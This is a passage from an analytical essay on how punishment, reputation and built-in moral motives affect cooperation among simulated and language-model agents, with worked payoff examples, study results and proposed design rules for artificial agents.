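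If a retributive punisher replaces the consequentialist, a defector saves 0.4 by not contributing but loses 1 to the fine, so contributing is better in every round, including the last. All five contribute and earn a total of 100, and the punisher never has to fine anyone.

The disadvantage appears when a fine cannot change the fined agent's behavior. If a software fault prevents one of the punisher's four co-players from contributing, the other four agents' contributions would yield 80 over the ten rounds without fines. A retributive punisher keeps fining the faulty agent, which reduces the total to 67. If all four working agents are retributive, the total drops to 28. If the fault stops all four co-players of a lone punisher from contributing, its fines reduce the total from 20 to −32.

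The retributive agent does better than the consequentialist against opponents that respond to threats, but worse against those that cannot. The consequentialist's failure also depends on the players knowing when the game will end. If there is always a 90 per cent chance of another round, the group can expect nine more. A fine that reforms a defector then adds as many as 18 units and destroys 1.3, so others have good reason to believe the consequentialist's threat.

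People may have solved this problem through their emotions. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* argues that morality evolved to commit us to behaviour that would otherwise be irrational, an idea it traces to the economist Robert Frank. Someone known to get angry when cheated does not need to persuade anyone that revenge would be worthwhile.

A machine could get the same benefit without anger. Its developer could choose a rule based on its consequences, publish it, and have the machine follow it without recalculating each time. The rule could spare agents that can't contribute, although defectors would then have a reason to pretend that they can't.

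The machine could also stop after a set number of fines, but too low a limit won't deter defection. With one punisher and a limit of three fines, a stubborn defector in the ten-round game loses 3 and saves 4, so it still gains by defecting. A limit of five would deter it. Even a rule the machine always follows won't deter agents that don't know about it.

Human retribution may be less indifferent to consequences than the retributive agent here. *Retributive Sentiments Track Both Deterrent and Compensatory Concerns in a Small-Scale Society* tested 74 Mentawai horticulturalists in Indonesia and 600 Americans, and reports that retributive feelings are sensitive both to deterring offenders and to compensating victims. If the fine of 1 went to the other members as compensation, the group would lose only the fee of 0.3. But the members would then profit from accusing one another, so somebody else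 should decide who is guilty.

### What simulations of moral agents have tested

Building morality into simulated agents is an older idea than most of this work on punishment. Hegde, Agarwal and Rao, in *Ethics, Prosperity and Society*, credit Peter Danielson with coining the term "artificial morality" in 1992. Danielson introduced moral agents to try to do better in games such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma. He later described agents as moral when they limit their own actions for the sake of shared benefits.

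Most of the later simulations have no fines like those in the public goods game. They are more useful for showing how a moral motive affects the agents that have it and how far other responses can replace punishment.

*Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* (Stenseke, 2022) simulates 100 agents that cross bridges to find food and sometimes fall into the water. Each agent's courage, generosity and honesty determine whether it rescues others, shares food and tells the truth about where food is. Agents adjust these traits according to what they find rewarding. The table shows a scaled death rate, averaged over ten runs.

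| What agents find rewarding | Death rate |
|---|---|
| Their own survival and food | 3.04 |
| Nothing (traits change only by selection) | 2.45 |
| Praise, and avoiding blame | 2.22 |
| A mixture of selfish and selfless goals | 1.84 |

Agents lose nothing by giving praise or blame, but agents that learned from it did only slightly better than agents that didn't learn at all. Stenseke attributes this partly to reckless self-sacrifice. A failed rescue kills both agents, so an attempt is worthwhile only if it has at least an even chance of success. Attempting only those rescues reduces the expected deaths per fall from 1 to 0.75, while attempting every rescue brings the figure back to 1, the same as if nobody helped. Praising every attempt encourages agents to try rescues that are more likely to fail than succeed, and fining everyone who stayed on the bridge would do the same.

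Hegde and colleagues give each agent a fixed level of ethics, which is its probability of giving 20 units to a neighbour instead of stealing 20 when it has the chance. Most of the time the agents play a prisoner's dilemma in which they cooperate more with partners who have good reputations. Thieves were richer at first, but ethical agents overtook them after 54 to 165 rounds, and sooner when gifts and thefts had larger effects on reputation. Thieves were penalised by losing other agents' cooperation, which largely took the place of the fines used in other models.

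Agents' reputations also depended on the balance between praise and blame. Suppose a theft lowers others' opinion of an agent by 0.03 and a gift raises it by 0.01. Ignoring the smaller effects of ordinary encounters, an agent's reputation then improves only if it gives more than 75 per cent of the time. An agent that goes from giving 10 per cent of the time to 50 per cent gains almost nothing, since its reputation will still sink to the bottom. If the two numbers are reversed, the threshold is 25 per cent and the same improvement restores the agent's reputation. Hegde and his co-authors conclude that rewarding good deeds gives unethical agents more reason to improve. But their agents could not change their level of ethics, so they did not test whether agents would respond to this incentive.

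#### How much an agent should care about itself

In *The Need for Greed in Artificial Decisionmakers*, Kremer-Herman and Gupta used Sugarscape, a simulated world in which agents gather two resources, trade, reproduce and sometimes kill one another for loot. When choosing where to move, each agent weighs its own happiness against its neighbours', and all agents in a society use the same weights. Each setting had 100 runs of 5,000 steps.

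Wholly selfless societies died out in 67 per cent of runs and wholly selfish ones in 62 per cent. Selfless agents gave way to their neighbours until they starved, and selfish agents killed one another. No society died out when agents gave equal weight to themselves and others.

The two extremes are not equally dangerous. When agents gave their own happiness a weight of 1 to 5 per cent, societies died out in 1 per cent of runs, and the rate stayed below 2 per cent up to a weight of 80 per cent. Such a small weight probably works as a tie-breaker that keeps agents from sacrificing themselves for almost no benefit. An agent that punished others and gave no weight to its own fees might need the same protection.

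In a second study, *A Case for Embedding Moral Reasoning in Artificial Agents Engaged in Conflict*, Kremer-Herman and Milkowski tested whether the environment could make up for selfish agents. They gave every agent a basic income, then made fighting more common by adding tribes, since agents attack only members of other tribes, or by raising the maximum loot. The table shows how many of 200 societies died out.

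| Tribes | Maximum loot | Selfish | Selfish, with basic income | Weigh everyone's happiness equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 71 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 103 | 25 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 157 | 117 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 177 | 151 | 0 |

When attacks brought little profit, a basic income worked almost as well as moral agents, but it did not once attacks became more profitable. Fines would address this more directly by reducing the profit from attacks, but the study did not include them. The moral societies contained no selfish agents, so their perfect record does not show that they could defend themselves against such agents.

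#### Moral types played by a language model

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) mixed moral and selfish agents in *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution*. GPT-5-mini controlled eight hunter-gatherers, two of each of four moral types. Universal agents help everyone and harm nobody, even when exploited. Reciprocal agents help those who help them in return, kin-focused agents help their families, and selfish agents help no one. The table shows the number of runs in which each type still had living members after 80 steps.

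| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Moral types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Agents could fight, which cost the attacker energy and hurt the target without material gain, much like altruistic punishment. The universal type never fights, yet it survived in 12 of the 20 runs, more than any other type. Selfish agents survived in only four. When food was scarce, selfish agents attacked one another first, so their decline did not depend on moral agents punishing them.

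When moral types were hidden, reciprocal agents sometimes mistook cooperators for selfish agents and refused to work with them. Zhou and colleagues call this the cost of moral judgment. A retributive punisher would have a worse version of this problem, because wrongly fining a cooperator does more damage than missing a hunt with one.

Most settings had four runs, so a difference between two survivals and three means very little. The prompts also described each agent's moral character, and the model's training data probably includes many stories in which generous people prosper. The results give some reason to doubt that moral agents need to punish to survive, but there were too few runs to settle the question.

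### Testing the design rules

The findings on punishment suggest several rules for developers. Each rests on particular simulations or experiments, and some of them conflict.

Making enforcement visible is among the best-supported approaches. In García and Traulsen's model, a visible fund led most groups to contribute even though only a minority paid for it. Such a fund also solves the consequentialist's problem, because its supporters pay before the game and the threat does not depend on anyone deciding later that a fine is worthwhile. But it works only if agents can tell a working fund from a fake.

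Limiting fines also makes sense in theory. With the usual values, four punishers take a total of 4 from a defector that gained only 0.4 by defecting. If they together fined it 0.5 and reduced their fees in proportion, they would still deter it and destroy only 0.65 instead of 5.2. The limit is even more useful when punishers make mistakes. In the earlier example, where one contributor in ten looks like a defector, it raises each agent's earnings from 1.48 to about 1.94 a round.

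Setting the limit too low is risky. Students in Ambrus and Greiner's experiment earned more when punishment was stronger, whether or not the records contained errors. People don't respond to payoffs as precisely as the calculation assumes, and learning agents may not either, so a fine that barely outweighs the gain from defecting could be the worst choice. Graduated fines produced more cooperation than strict ones among random partners, but less among fixed neighbours.

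A ban on punishing non-punishers would remove the mechanism that can sustain any rule, however harmful. The ban has a drawback, because in Sigmund and colleagues' model, pool punishers dominated only when they also fined those who did not contribute to the punishment pool. Unlike evolution, developers of artificial agents can build in a willingness to enforce rules, as Tang and colleagues did, or fund enforcement with a compulsory fee. The ban is therefore easier to justify for machines than the evolutionary models suggest, at least while developers control how the machines behave.

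Choosing partners instead of fining them works well when agents can withhold benefits from those they reject. Zhou and colleagues' reciprocal agents, for example, chose whom to hunt with. Partner choice cannot protect a public good such as a stable climate, because rejected agents still benefit from it. Agents that others misjudge may also never get another chance to show that they cooperate.

Assigning enforcement to one agent avoids second-order free riding and prevents several punishers from each fining the same offender. A single enforcer can keep the total fine to 0.5, whereas four independent punishers would have to coordinate to do so. But the managers in Seyedin and colleagues' experiment made private deals for votes and were rarely voted out. The ability to leave is a useful safeguard, as it was in Fowler's model. If nobody can leave, the enforcer needs another check, such as public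 records and a right of appeal.

On this evidence, building a general urge to punish into every agent seems like a bad idea. A better design would probably let most agents report defectors and refuse to work with them, and leave fines to a few agents bound by a published rule and a limit. No simulation discussed here has tested that full combination.

### Do artificial agents evolve?

One objection to much of this evidence is that the evolutionary models depend on agents having offspring or imitators, and artificial agents need not have either. If a developer programs an agent to punish, the agent will keep punishing however much it loses, so there may be no second-order free-rider problem to solve.

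But people also copy software that does well and abandon software that does not. Suppose punishing lowers an agent's earnings by 1 per cent, and the ratio of punishers to non-punishers falls by the same 1 per cent each time customers renew their agents. The ratio will halve after about 69 renewals, even if no agent reproduces or changes its own behaviour. That takes nearly six years with monthly renewals and about ten weeks with daily ones. Anagnou and colleagues similarly note that selection in their model can represent either genetic inheritance or the imitation of successful strategies.

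Further training can also select against punishment if it rewards agents for their own earnings. Customers can have the same effect when they edit an agent's instructions to save on fees. These edits act like mutation, which ruled out full cooperation in Wolff's model.

The comparison with evolution still has limits. Customers and regulators can select for things other than earnings, and a law could require every agent to pay for enforcement. A developer can also change millions of agents in a single update, whereas mutations in the models arise one agent at a time. An update that removed punishment could therefore push a population below the threshold for deterrence overnight, without a gradual decline that might serve as a warning.

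Who owns the agents also matters. If one company runs every agent in a market, it receives all the benefit of their cooperation, so it has a reason to keep the punishers even if they earn less than the others. But Kremer-Herman and Milkowski point out that agents in a shared environment often come from many designers with different aims. Each company then does best if its competitors' agents do the punishing, so the second-order free-rider problem returns among the companies.
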